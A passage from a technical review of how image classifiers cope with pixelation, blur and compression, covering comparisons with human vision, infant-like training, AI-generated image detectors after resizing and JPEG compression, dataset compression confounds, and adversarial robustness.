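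Results from an older method support the same conclusion. It inserts 50 extra trained tokens before the first block. At 16 pixels it kept 42.6 percent, matching LR-TK0, but its weighted score was slightly worse than the unrepaired model's at 32 pixels and above. When some of the model's original weights were allowed to change during training, the model kept only 32.8 percent with the corrections and 31.1 percent without them. The original weights evidently contain knowledge useful for coarse images.

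### What each experiment rules out

| Experiment | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on coarse birds and cars | Lost detail as the main cause of failure on those images | Which of the other three causes is at work |
| Testing a coarse-trained AlexNet on sharp cars | Lost detail as the reason that networks fail on an unfamiliar resolution | Whether texture, edges or early layers matter most |
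| Retraining on averaged images of stained tissue | Distribution shift as the cause of the fall in accuracy there | How much detail everyday photographs need |
| Suppressing texture or shape | The idea that convolutional networks cannot recognise objects when texture is weak | Whether texture or local shape matters more |
| Resizing with a smooth filter | Block edges as a necessary cause of failure | Whether block edges add to the damage |
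| Repairing the signals of frozen models | The idea that all the lost accuracy at 16 pixels reflects lost detail | The cause of most of the remaining loss |

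## Comparisons with human vision

Researchers use human performance as the standard for coarsening tests. A classifier that can't name the object in an altered picture has made a mistake if people still can, but if people can't either, the picture may no longer have a right answer.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and networks should see the same altered images and choose from the same answers. Few people could memorise ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so researchers often offer 16 broad ones, such as dog, car and clock, and convert the network's output to match. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) averaged a network's probabilities over the narrow categories inside each broad one and took the broad category with the highest average as its answer.

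Viewing time should be short, because most classifiers process a picture once, while a person with unlimited time can look again, lean back or squint. Burgert's group allowed a fifth of a second in their suppression study, but the workers who checked the Pixel attack took about four seconds.

Each person should also see each photograph at only one level of coarseness. Seeing a blurred version first slows later recognition, according to seven experiments in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*. Showing a blurred picture for a tenth of a second was enough to slow recognition, and the effect lasted at least 105 seconds. Breaking the picture into fragments did not have this effect.

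Visual experience is the hardest thing to equalise between people and networks. People see distant, foggy and badly lit objects all their lives, while a network trained on ImageNet learns from mostly sharp photographs. A gap in their performance may therefore come from this difference in experience rather than from how each processes images.

### Blocky portraits

*The Recognition of Faces* (Harmon, 1973) describes an early test of how much detail people need to recognize a face. A computer averaged portraits into a grid of 16 × 16 squares, the same operation as block averaging today, and rounded each square to one of 8 or 16 shades of grey. Harmon showed 14 of these portraits to 28 people, who chose each name from a list of 28. They were right 48 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent expected from guessing.

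People recognized some pixelated faces 96 percent of the time and others only 10 percent. Harmon suspected that the position of the grid made the difference, since an eye that fills one square is preserved better than an eye split between two. He shifted the grid by half a square in each direction and had people rank the four versions of each face. In a new test with the best positions, recognition rose to 95 percent. An attacker who picks the grid position that is worst for a classifier may therefore also make the picture harder for people to recognize, so a human check should use the attacked images and not randomly pixelated ones.

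Blocky portraits become easier to recognise when the viewer squints, steps back or moves the picture. All three actions blur the image. Blurring cannot add information about the face, so the squares must interfere with recognition.

Harmon and Julesz investigated why pixelated pictures are hard to recognise in a 1973 paper in *Science*. They found that noise did much more harm when its spatial frequencies were close to those of the picture, so the fine detail created by the squares does not all interfere equally. Harmon illustrates this with a pixelated portrait of Abraham Lincoln whose real content stops at 10 cycles per picture height, meaning waves that repeat ten times from top to bottom. Everything finer is a by-product of the squares. Removing all of it made Lincoln much easier to recognise. Removing only the part above 40 cycles softened the sharp edges but helped very little, while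 removing only the part from 10 to 40 cycles helped more.

These by-products are strongest just above 10 cycles, so either their strength or their frequency could explain the result. To separate the two explanations, Harmon and Julesz added random noise of equal strength to a smoothly blurred portrait. Noise next to the picture's own frequencies still hid the face better than noise at least two octaves away (a fourfold difference in frequency, such as 10 to 40 cycles). Vision scientists call this effect critical-band masking.

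Morrone, Burr and Ross (1983) later complicated the masking explanation in *Added noise restores recognizability of coarse quantized images*. They made blocky portraits easier to recognise by adding more high-frequency noise, without weakening the artefacts introduced by the squares. Masking predicts that the added noise would make the portraits harder to recognise. They suggested that the extra noise stops the visual system from organising the picture into blocks, which lets the face re-emerge.

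Uttal, Baruch and Allen (1995), in *Combining image degradations in a recognition task*, tested how blurring and pixelation affect recognition. They showed 12 aircraft silhouettes, each for a tenth of a second, to six to eight trained observers. People recognised the silhouettes almost perfectly after smooth blurring alone, but pixelation alone lowered their scores, more so with larger blocks. Blurring the pixelated silhouettes raised scores for blocks of five and seven pixels, but not three. Blurring before pixelating also gave higher scores than pixelation alone at the largest block size, although this order leaves the block edges sharp. With random dots scattered over the picture, blurring lowered scores at the two smaller block sizes. In an earlier experiment where people only had to tell two silhouettes apart, blurring never helped.

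Blurring a pixelated image helps people recognize it only under some conditions, and masking alone does not explain which ones. But the improvement shows that people, like networks, do not use all the information in a pixelated image, so human scores underestimate how accurately such images can be recognized.

### How few pixels people need

Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, found that people could identify what kind of scene a photograph shows from only 32 × 32 colour pixels. At that size, they also named four or five objects in the scene with 80 percent accuracy, even though some of those objects were unrecognisable when cut out and shown alone.

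The surrounding scene can help people identify objects that cover very few pixels. In an example discussed in xcorr's *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011), one observer correctly labelled a sink that covered only about 8 × 4 pixels. Someone who recognises a bathroom can infer that a pale smudge at the right height is probably a sink. As xcorr notes, it is puzzling that the viewer has to recognise the bathroom from objects that are themselves unrecognisable.

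The number of pixels needed depends on the picture. Judd, Durand and Torralba, in *Fixations on Low-Resolution Images*, sorted 168 photographs by the lowest resolution at which one of them could understand each picture:

| Photographs | Height needed (pixels) |
|---|---|
| One large object or a simple landscape | 16–32 |
| Several objects | 32–64 |
| Many small details, or abstract | 64–128 |

This was one person's informal estimate, but the group also tracked the eyes of 64 people as they looked at the pictures at eight resolutions. People agreed more on where to look as the pictures' height increased, but this agreement levelled off somewhere between 16 and 64 pixels.

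These figures do not show that people are better than the networks in LR0.FM at the same task. They look better than the networks' scores at 32 pixels, but naming a kind of scene is much easier than naming a breed of dog or a type of aircraft.

Tolerance of blur may also take time to develop. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, toddlers recognised familiar objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic images, and better than from blurred ones.

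### Noise confined to one band of frequencies

Subramanian's group adapted critical-band masking to compare people with networks on photographs. The idea is to add noise at one range of spatial frequencies at a time. If the noise ruins recognition, the observer depends on information in that range, and if it does no harm, the observer doesn't need it. The experiment had five steps:

1. Take 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, convert them to grey and reduce their contrast to 20 percent.
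2. Add random noise confined to one of seven bands, each an octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image.
3. Vary the strength of the noise over four levels, and leave some images without noise.
4. For each band, find the strength that lowers an observer's accuracy to 50 percent.
5. Fit a bell curve to the sensitivities in the seven bands and measure its width.

Fourteen people, recruited online, did the task with unlimited viewing time, after 50 practice images with feedback. The 76 networks included convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained networks. With *k* for the number of the band, from 0 to 6, the fitted curve and its width in octaves are

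$$f(k) = A\,e^{-(k-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)} \qquad\qquad \text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

The bandwidth is the distance between the two points where the curve falls to half its height. In a band *w* octaves wide, the highest frequency is 2^*w* times the lowest.

| Observer | Bandwidth (octaves) | Highest frequency divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| People, from their averaged results | 1.00 | 2.0 |
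| People, average of 14 separate fits | 1.43 | 2.7 |
| Narrowest network (a vision transformer) | 2.30 | 4.9 |
| Widest network (an adversarially trained ResNet-50) | 5.98 | 63 |

The human band runs from about 28 to 56 cycles per image, or one cycle every four to eight pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Earlier experiments had found a similarly narrow band for recognising letters and striped patterns. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' bands as two to four times as wide as the human one, though the widest is nearly six times as wide. People can therefore ignore noise at frequencies above or below the human band, but it disrupts the networks.

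The width of the human band is uncertain. Each network is a single observer, so the average of the separate human fits, 1.43 octaves, may be the fairer comparison. By that measure, the networks' bands are 1.6 to 4.2 times as wide as the human one. The human curve also rests on little data. With the published values of *A*, μ and σ (4.00, 4.50 and 0.42), its height is about 2 in the bands centred on 28 and 56 cycles and almost zero in the other five. Seven octave-wide steps cannot measure a one-octave band precisely. Participants could also take unlimited time, so they may have coped better with noise than they would have at a quick glance.

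The result doesn't mean that people need this band. The strongest pixelation in ImageNet-C, with 4-pixel blocks, cannot represent waves above 28 cycles per image. Torralba's 32-pixel scenes contained nothing above 16, and people still recognised them, so they can use lower frequencies when the usual ones are missing. Subramanian's group note that adding noise to a band and deleting it give different results in people. The experiment measures which noise is harmful, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people would cope with a coarse picture.

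### What the correlations show

Subramanian's group then tested whether a network's band predicts other differences from human vision. The band's width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together explained 51 percent of the variance in shape bias across networks on the 2019 hybrid images. Width alone explained 29 percent, and networks with narrower bands had more shape bias.

The correlation between high shape bias and a narrower band comes from networks that also differ in design, size and training data. Vision transformers and networks trained on very large datasets had high shape bias, and either their design or their data could have caused both the shape bias and the narrower band. The objections that Kim's group raised to the shape-bias measure also apply here.

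For adversarially trained networks, the three measurements explained 66 percent of the variance in accuracy under PGD. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the group lists only ten such networks, all versions of ResNet-50. With ten networks, three measurements unrelated to robustness would explain about a third of the variance by chance, compared with 4 percent with 76 networks.

The relationship is also the opposite of the one for shape bias. The more strongly a network had trained against attacks, the more robust it was and the wider its band became. Because these networks differ only in the strength of that training, this result is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison across all 76. But it does not support the group's suggestion that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust.

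The link between width and robustness depends on the strength of the attack. The main test used an L-infinity budget of 0.1, about 25/255, which is far larger than the standard 4/255. When the group repeated the test at 4/255, the correlation disappeared among adversarially trained networks. They think the weaker attack was too easy to reveal differences between these networks.

The scoring may account for part of the widening. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise, so a little noise in almost any band can push them below 50 percent accuracy, which makes their bands look wide. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, therefore divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. Subramanian's group had tried a similar correction on some of their networks and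 got similar bands.

Gavrikov and Keuper measured 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, using all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 categories. They concluded that the band mostly explains generalisation poorly. Its centre correlated with none of their benchmarks, and the relationship between its width and them had many exceptions. Their account of adversarial training is inconsistent, because they describe adversarially trained networks as clustering among the narrowest bands but conclude that adversarial robustness goes with wider ones. It is therefore still unclear whether adversarial training widens the band under the corrected measurement.

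### Training that imitates infant vision

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their eyesight improves over years. In 2025, researchers tested whether networks also benefit from starting with poor vision. They combined decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered training images to match each age in three ways:

- Sharpness: they blurred each image with a Gaussian filter that narrowed with age.
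- Contrast: they split the image into waves and deleted those weaker than a threshold, which fell with age.
- Colour: they blended a grey copy with the original, and the share of the original rose with age.

For an image *w* pixels wide and eyesight *a*, written as a fraction such as 20/600, the width of the blur is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,a}$$

Someone with 20/600 vision sees at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 600. For a 224-pixel image, that is equivalent to a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 for 20/20 vision.

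The researchers mainly used ResNet-50 and trained it for 300 passes through the data. The middle of their three schedules advanced the simulated age by two months per pass, so it reached 25 years halfway through training. The comparison network had the same design, data and random image changes, but no infant stage.

As blur increased, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the accuracy of the network with infant-like training roughly followed the scores of 20 people from an earlier experiment. The researchers also tested the networks on 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. At high strengths, infant-like training doubled accuracy under noise, blur and weather effects, and tripled or quadrupled it for a group of four corruptions that includes pixelation and JPEG compression.

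At the strongest settings, accuracy also rose from 17 to 40 percent under the one-step L-infinity attack and from 11 to 39 percent under PGD. These gains do not show robustness to standard attacks, because the largest PGD budget was only 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. A change that small is a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps, and rounding the attacked image to ordinary 8-bit values would erase it.

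Adversarial training did well against the one-step attacks, but infant-like training was about twice as accurate under the strongest impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Infant-like training also took less than a quarter of the computing time. The comparison with ordinary training may overstate the method's benefit, because better training recipes alone make ResNet-50 much more robust to corruption.

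When the researchers trained networks with only one of the three changes, limited contrast gave the broadest gains. Reduced sharpness and reduced colour helped mainly against some kinds of blur and JPEG compression, and did little against noise or weather. Combining all three changes worked best. Showing the same altered images in random order gave a weaker shape bias than showing them in order of age.

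*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea but does not repeat the experiment. Cai and colleagues trained networks on unlabelled videos, moving from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp while keeping the frames in their natural order. Networks that had this training before standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks that had only standard training, including on unfamiliar kinds of images.

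### How close current models come

Recent models are nearly as robust as people to some kinds of mild, uniform coarsening. In the suppression study, a CLIP transformer kept almost as much of its accuracy as people did when a filter smoothed away texture. The infant-trained network came close to human scores under Gaussian blur, though the researchers trained only one copy for that comparison.

Classifiers still do much worse than people when an attacker chooses the pixelation. Even DINOv2, which scored highest against the Pixel attack in the main ImageNet-UA results, misclassified most of the altered images, although people could still name nearly all of them.

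A direct comparison of people and classifiers is missing for images of 32 pixels and below. LR0.FM has no human scores, and Torralba tested people on a different task. A matched test would give people and classifiers the same small photographs and the same 16 categories, and would enlarge the photographs smoothly so that block edges don't put either at a disadvantage.

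## Detectors of AI-generated images after resizing and compression

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, real and generated. The correct label depends on how an image was made, so a photograph of a dog and a generated picture of the same dog have different labels. Resizing or compressing the generated picture does not change its correct label, but it may remove the evidence for that label. A coarse picture of a dog still has the outline of a dog, whereas the only sign that a picture is generated may be a faint pattern in its finest detail, which mild compression can erase without anyone noticing.

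Human judgment, the usual standard in tests of coarsening, is unreliable for identifying AI-generated images. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, showed 153 people one image at a time and asked whether it was real or edited by AI. They judged 71.6 percent of the real photographs correctly, and 63.8 percent of the photographs in which an AI system had filled in a region, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Researchers therefore have to label images using records of where each one came from.

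### The traces that generators leave

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Many do this on a small, compressed version of the picture, which a separate network, the decoder, then turns into pixels. The decoder enlarges a small grid in stages, and each enlargement can leave a regular pattern. A decoder that doubles the grid three times can leave patterns that repeat every 8, 4 and 2 pixels. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) describes such patterns as sharp peaks in an image's frequency spectrum. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator, leave similar peaks because they also enlarge small grids.

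Generated images also lack something that photographs have. A camera's sensor adds random noise to every picture, mostly at high frequencies. The decoder comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. Nebioglu and colleagues argue that the rebuilt image is close to the average of all the images *x* that share the same compressed version *z*. The variation among real images splits into two parts:

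$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)\big]$$

An autoencoder's compressed version of an image has little room for random noise, so the rebuilt image leaves most of it out. Decoded images are therefore smoother than photographs at the finest scale. This argument assumes that training mainly minimises squared error. Newer autoencoders are also trained for other goals, but Nebioglu's group found the same smoothing in them.

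Researchers train a detector on labelled real and generated images without describing these traces to it, and training strengthens its response to anything that separates the two groups. Nebioglu and colleagues found that one detector had learned to recognise images processed by an autoencoder. When they passed real photographs through an autoencoder without generating any new content, the detector labelled 91 percent of them as generated, compared with 1 percent of the untouched photographs.

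A detector trained on the output of one autoencoder can miss images made with another, because autoencoders differ. Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, trained a detector on real photographs and copies rebuilt by the autoencoder of one version of Stable Diffusion. The detector caught 97.3 percent of the images from that generator, but only 16.8 percent from a newer version, SDXL, and 35.3 percent from another generator, Flux.

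### What posting an image online removes

Social networks usually shrink and recompress posted images. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that this can weaken or remove the fine traces that many detectors need. If a platform halves an image's width and height, the smaller version cannot hold any wave shorter than four original pixels. A decoder's 2-pixel pattern disappears, and its 8-pixel pattern becomes a 4-pixel one, which the detector may not recognise. Averaging pixels during resizing also removes most of the sensor noise from real photographs, making them more like generated images. JPEG compression then rounds the strength of each remaining wave, which reduces faint waves to zero.

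In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images two to six times each across eight messaging and social platforms, including WhatsApp, Instagram and X. Of the 17 detectors they tested, 14 then caught fewer of the generated images. For three of these, the share they caught fell by 72, 80 and 97 percentage points.

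Three other detectors caught nearly the same share of generated images before and after sending. DRCT caught 93.5 percent before and 92.8 percent after, DIRE 89.7 and 90.3 percent, and DNF 90.6 and 91.0 percent. DRCT uses a diffusion model only in training, to make rebuilt images to learn from, and classifies the test image directly. DIRE and DNF run a diffusion model on the test image. DIRE uses the model to rebuild the image and measures the difference between the two versions, because diffusion models tend to rebuild generated images more accurately than photographs. That difference can be spread over the whole image, so it may depend less on the finest detail.

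DRCT was less stable in another test. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared five detectors, including its own, CuRe, on images from 20 generators. No detector received extra training on altered images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and on generated images.

| Detector | Unaltered (%) | JPEG quality 70 (%) | JPEG quality 30 (%) | Half size (%) |
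|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 74.7 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 77.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 92.7 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.2 |

GAPL's accuracy did not fall when the images shrank to half size, but it fell 16.6 points under heavy compression, so GAPL cannot rely mainly on the finest detail. CuRe still classified 90.4 percent of the heavily compressed images correctly, so much of the evidence survived compression. Even if a perfect detector existed for the unaltered images, lost detail could account for at most 9.6 points of GAPL's drop. The other 7 or more points came from GAPL failing to use the evidence that remained.

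### Fourteen detectors on images from recent generators

The generators in most detection benchmarks are several years old. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DailyBench*, built a new one with images from seven recent generators, including FLUX.2, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. Detectors that had scored 91 to 96 percent on GenImage, an older benchmark, scored 52 to 79 percent on the new fully generated images. Training them on images from a recent generator, Qwen-Image, restored much of the loss. The group then compressed the test images, or blurred them with a filter five pixels wide. These are the results for eight of the 14 retrained detectors:

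| Detector | Unaltered (%) | JPEG 90 (%) | JPEG 75 (%) | JPEG 50 (%) | Mild blur, σ = 1 (%) | Strongest blur, σ = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 88.7 | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| LTD | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 78.3 | 92.3 | 77.7 |
| DINO-Det | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| B-Free | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 70.2 |
| NPR | 89.0 | 88.6 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
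| DDA | 84.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 57.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| UniFD | 79.0 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| ForgeLens | 76.5 | 83.7 | 70.3 | 54.9 | 67.8 | 51.3 |

FPD is the group's own detector. Averaged over all 14 detectors, accuracy was 82.1 percent on unaltered images, 81.9 percent at JPEG quality 90, 79.6 percent at 75 and 71.4 percent at 50. Compression at quality 50 therefore removed about a third of the detectors' advantage over guessing.

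Jiang, Tang and colleagues conclude that most detectors degrade as blur increases because they rely on fine artefacts. Their results support this less well for blur than for compression. At JPEG quality 50, 12 of the 14 detectors lost more than five points, but at the strongest blur only four did, and three scored higher than on unaltered images. The blur was also weaker than its label of σ = 5 suggests, because the filter was only five pixels wide. A bell curve with that σ is nearly flat over five pixels, so the filter acts much like plain averaging and keeps about half the amplitude of a wave that repeats every eight pixels.

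The difference between the effects of JPEG compression and blur is clearest for NPR, which compares neighbouring pixels. It lost 21 points under heavy JPEG compression but less than two under the strongest blur. Blur weakens a faint trace but may leave enough of it to detect, while JPEG rounds it to zero and adds false edges between its 8 × 8 blocks.

Other tests also found that detectors built on fine local patterns are fragile under compression. In *RA-Det* (2026), NPR and a similar detector lost more accuracy under mild compression and blur than UniFD, which applies a simple classifier to features from the image-text model CLIP. *TextRich* (2026) found that NPR was the best detector of text-heavy images from GPT-Image-2 but that JPEG compression weakened it. *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested small detectors trained without altered images,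 and compression and blur caused the largest changes.

### PatchCraft and a constraint on training

PatchCraft detects generated images by comparing how neighbouring pixels vary in richly textured and in plain patches. Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, tried to make it less dependent on quirks of its training images by regularisation, a general name for constraints on what a network learns. Their method works in four steps:

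1. Freeze the part of PatchCraft that computes texture features.
2. Describe each training image's layout by cutting it repeatedly with straight lines, each placed where it best separates regions of different colour.
3. Train a new final layer on the texture features and the layout description together.
4. Discard the weights on the layout description, and classify new images from the texture features alone.

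The layout descriptions of real and generated images are almost the same, so a detector cannot use them alone to distinguish the images. Training with them still changes the weights on the texture features.

On GenImage, regularisation raised PatchCraft's average accuracy from 82.4 to 90.4 percent. After JPEG compression at quality 95, which few people would notice, the regularised version was 18.55 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Unless compression raised the regularised version's accuracy above 90.4 percent, the ordinary version had lost at least 10 points, falling to 71.9 percent or less. At quality 50, the regularised version was less accurate than the ordinary one.

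Haque and colleagues blame the edges between JPEG's patches, which they think the regularised detector mistakes for structure in the scene, but they did not test this. The deployed detector no longer receives any layout description, so false edges can affect it only through the same texture features that the ordinary version uses. The same regularisation helped AIDE, a detector that combines fine patterns with CLIP features, at every quality level. Regularisation that helps at light compression may therefore not help at heavy compression, and the result can depend on which features the detector uses.

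### Detectors that hold up

Some detectors withstand compression well. Cozzolino and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of DINOv3, leaving DINOv3's own parameters unchanged. They used photographs and images from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across ten generators, the largest version averaged 98.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of real from generated images. Its accuracy changed little under resizing and under JPEG compression down to quality 55. Only strong blur or noise reduced it severely, and the detector then missed generated images but still almost never mislabelled photographs.

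One reason is that the software shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels before passing it to the detector. For a 1,024-pixel image, this removes every pattern that repeats more often than about every nine pixels. The detector therefore has to rely on coarser traces, and further shrinking or compression removes little that it could have used.

Cozzolino's group located that evidence by making near-copies of real photographs. They added noise to a photograph part of the way, then let a diffusion model remove it, which gives a picture with the same content but generated pixels. The detector soon labelled these copies as generated, although they looked almost the same as the originals. The group then built hybrids that combined the slow waves of one version with the fast waves of the other:

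| Slow waves (broad structure) | Fast waves (fine detail) | Tendency of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Generated copy | Real photograph | Generated |
| Real photograph | Generated copy | Real |

The detector relied on low frequencies. Replacing even a narrow band of the lowest frequencies in a regenerated image with those of the real photograph was enough to make the detector classify it as real. Both versions show the same scene, so the relevant difference is statistical. The group attributed it to the regenerated images varying less than real ones in the diffusion model's compressed representation. But they made the copies with only two versions of Stable Diffusion, and newer generators may leave different low-frequency traces.

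JPEG compression can still hurt a detector built on DINOv3. In DailyBench, DINO-Det, which also uses the largest version of DINOv3, lost 10 points at JPEG quality 50 but only about one under the strongest blur. The two studies used different training images and generators.

Nebioglu and colleagues tested two commercial detection services on photographs in which an AI system had filled in a region, using 1,000 images per service. Before further alterations, the services were 92.6 and 91.4 percent accurate. Under blur (σ = 3), a bright spot of light, or JPEG compression at quality 80, the first remained at least 69 percent accurate and the second at least 88 percent. Both fell to about 55 percent when the researchers removed the trace that the generator's autoencoder leaves across the whole image, without changing the generated content.

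A full Gaussian blur with σ = 3 leaves only 6 percent of a wave that repeats every eight pixels and half of one that repeats every 16. The second service still scored at least 88 percent, so it must have relied on features coarser than the finest decoder patterns. The drop to 55 percent shows that these features were mostly a by-product of processing the whole image, because the generated region was unchanged. A detector can therefore withstand blur and compression without recognising generated content.

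The detectors also rely on different by-products of image generation. The detector that labelled 91 percent of photographs as generated after they had passed through an autoencoder relied heavily on the traces the autoencoder left. Similar processing lowered the DINOv3 detector's accuracy on real photographs only from 97.9 to 95.5 percent, so that detector relies mainly on traces of the diffusion process itself.

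### Detectors that learn the compression instead

All of these results depend on how researchers saved their images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six common datasets for training detectors and found that in each one the real photographs had been compressed as JPEGs, while the generated images were lossless PNG files. In GenImage, the photographs come from ImageNet, and most were saved at JPEG quality 96. A detector can score almost perfectly on such data by recognising JPEG compression, without learning anything about generators.

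Such a detector classifies generated test images as real once they are compressed. Grommelt and colleagues saw this even at JPEG quality 95. Compression may have destroyed the generator's traces, or it may have added the mark that the detector associates with real photographs. To separate these two possible causes, they compressed real photographs of faces that had never been JPEG files. A real photograph has no generator traces to destroy, so any change in the detector's output must come from the compression itself.

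| Version of the real photographs | Correctly labelled real (%) |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5 |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.8 |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.9 |
| JPEG quality 80 | 99.95 |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100.0 |

Compression seemed to help the detector recognize real photographs, because it had learned to associate compression with real images. The same association makes compression look more destructive than it is when the detector is tested on generated images. Image size caused a similar problem. Generators produce images of fixed sizes, and detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data.

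Duan trained two detectors on photographs and rebuilt copies, and deliberately biased one by applying JPEG compression only to its training photographs. That detector labelled 83.1 percent of compressed photographs as real, but only 26.6 percent of ordinary ones. It caught all the uncompressed generated images and 21 percent of the compressed ones. The other detector caught 99.3 percent of the uncompressed generated images and just 3.2 percent of the compressed ones, so compression can defeat a detector even without this deliberate bias.

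Saving every image as JPEG does not solve the problem if the real and generated images are saved at different qualities. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, evaluated detectors on 2,000 JPEG images of faces, half of them generated. They checked the rounding steps stored in 250 files of each kind and found that the real photographs all shared one table of steps, while the generated images all shared another, much finer one. Software could have separated the two groups from these tables alone. The best detector separated the real and generated images almost perfectly, but on a second set of 80 screenshots no detector did measurably better than guessing. Singh and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the detectors failed because the pictures were different or because the screenshots lacked the compression cue.

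### Saving every image the same way

In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) studied detectors that need no training and tested a correction. One of these detectors rebuilds an image with an autoencoder and measures how far the result is from the original. The distance should be smaller for generated images than for real ones. The detector uses LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visible difference, which the researchers tried with two networks, AlexNet and VGG.

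The test set contained 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. Results are given as AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With AlexNet, the detector appeared to improve as compression increased.

Compression can improve detection without adding information about how the images were made. Suppose the average distance between an image and its reconstruction is 10 for photographs and 8 for generated images. Compression smooths images, which makes them easier to reconstruct. If it lowers the distance by only 1 for photographs, because they already lost some detail in an earlier compression, and by 2 for generated images, the gap grows from 2 to 3 and detection improves.

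Zhou and Wang then saved every image, real and generated, at JPEG quality 95 before applying any further compression.

| Detector and files | Before further compression | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original files | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, all saved at quality 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG, original files | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG, all saved at quality 95 | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

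The control halved AlexNet's apparent gain, from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from one generator, BigGAN, whose images are only 128 pixels wide. AlexNet's score on these images rose from 0.879 to 0.979 under heavy compression, probably because enlarging and then compressing such small images leaves an unusual pattern. Compression lowered VGG's score with or without the control, so the two networks showed opposite trends on the same images. Changing how the software resized the images also reversed AlexNet's trend. Measured robustness to compression can therefore depend as much on how the images were prepared as on the detector.

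This control gives all images the same final compression step but does not undo earlier ones. The photographs have still been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images once, and a sensitive detector could learn that difference. Removing such differences from the training data is more thorough. When Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on GenImage with compression and size matched, accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points, and the detectors became more robust to JPEG compression.

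The flaw affects how far some of the other results can be trusted. PatchCraft's sharp loss at JPEG quality 95 came on GenImage, where compression distinguishes the real photographs from the generated images, so the detector may have lost that false cue as well as a generator trace. ForgeLens gained 7 points at JPEG quality 90 in DailyBench, which generator traces alone would not explain. CuRe scored 90.4 percent at quality 30, so the real and generated images still differed, but part of that difference could be their compression history. Cozzolino and colleagues trained their DINOv3 detector on the corrected version of GenImage, so its steadiness under compression is better evidence that it responds to coarse traces of the generator.

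## How robustness to norm-bounded noise relates to robustness to coarsening

Most research on defending classifiers concerns norm-bounded noise. Training against this noise helps only modestly against coarsening, and mainly when an attacker chooses the coarsening. On images coarsened by a fixed amount, it usually looks harmful. This is a reason to test robustness to coarsening separately.

### Training on noise and the Pixel attack

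Kaufmann and colleagues tested many classifiers against both noise and the Pixel attack, which optimises how strongly to pixelate each block of a photograph. The table gives the classifiers' ImageNet accuracies in percent. The noise column uses PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the UA2 column gives the average accuracy over eight attacks other than noise, and the Pixel column uses the attack at medium strength.

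| Classifier | Clean | Noise | UA2 | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity noise (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise (budget 5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
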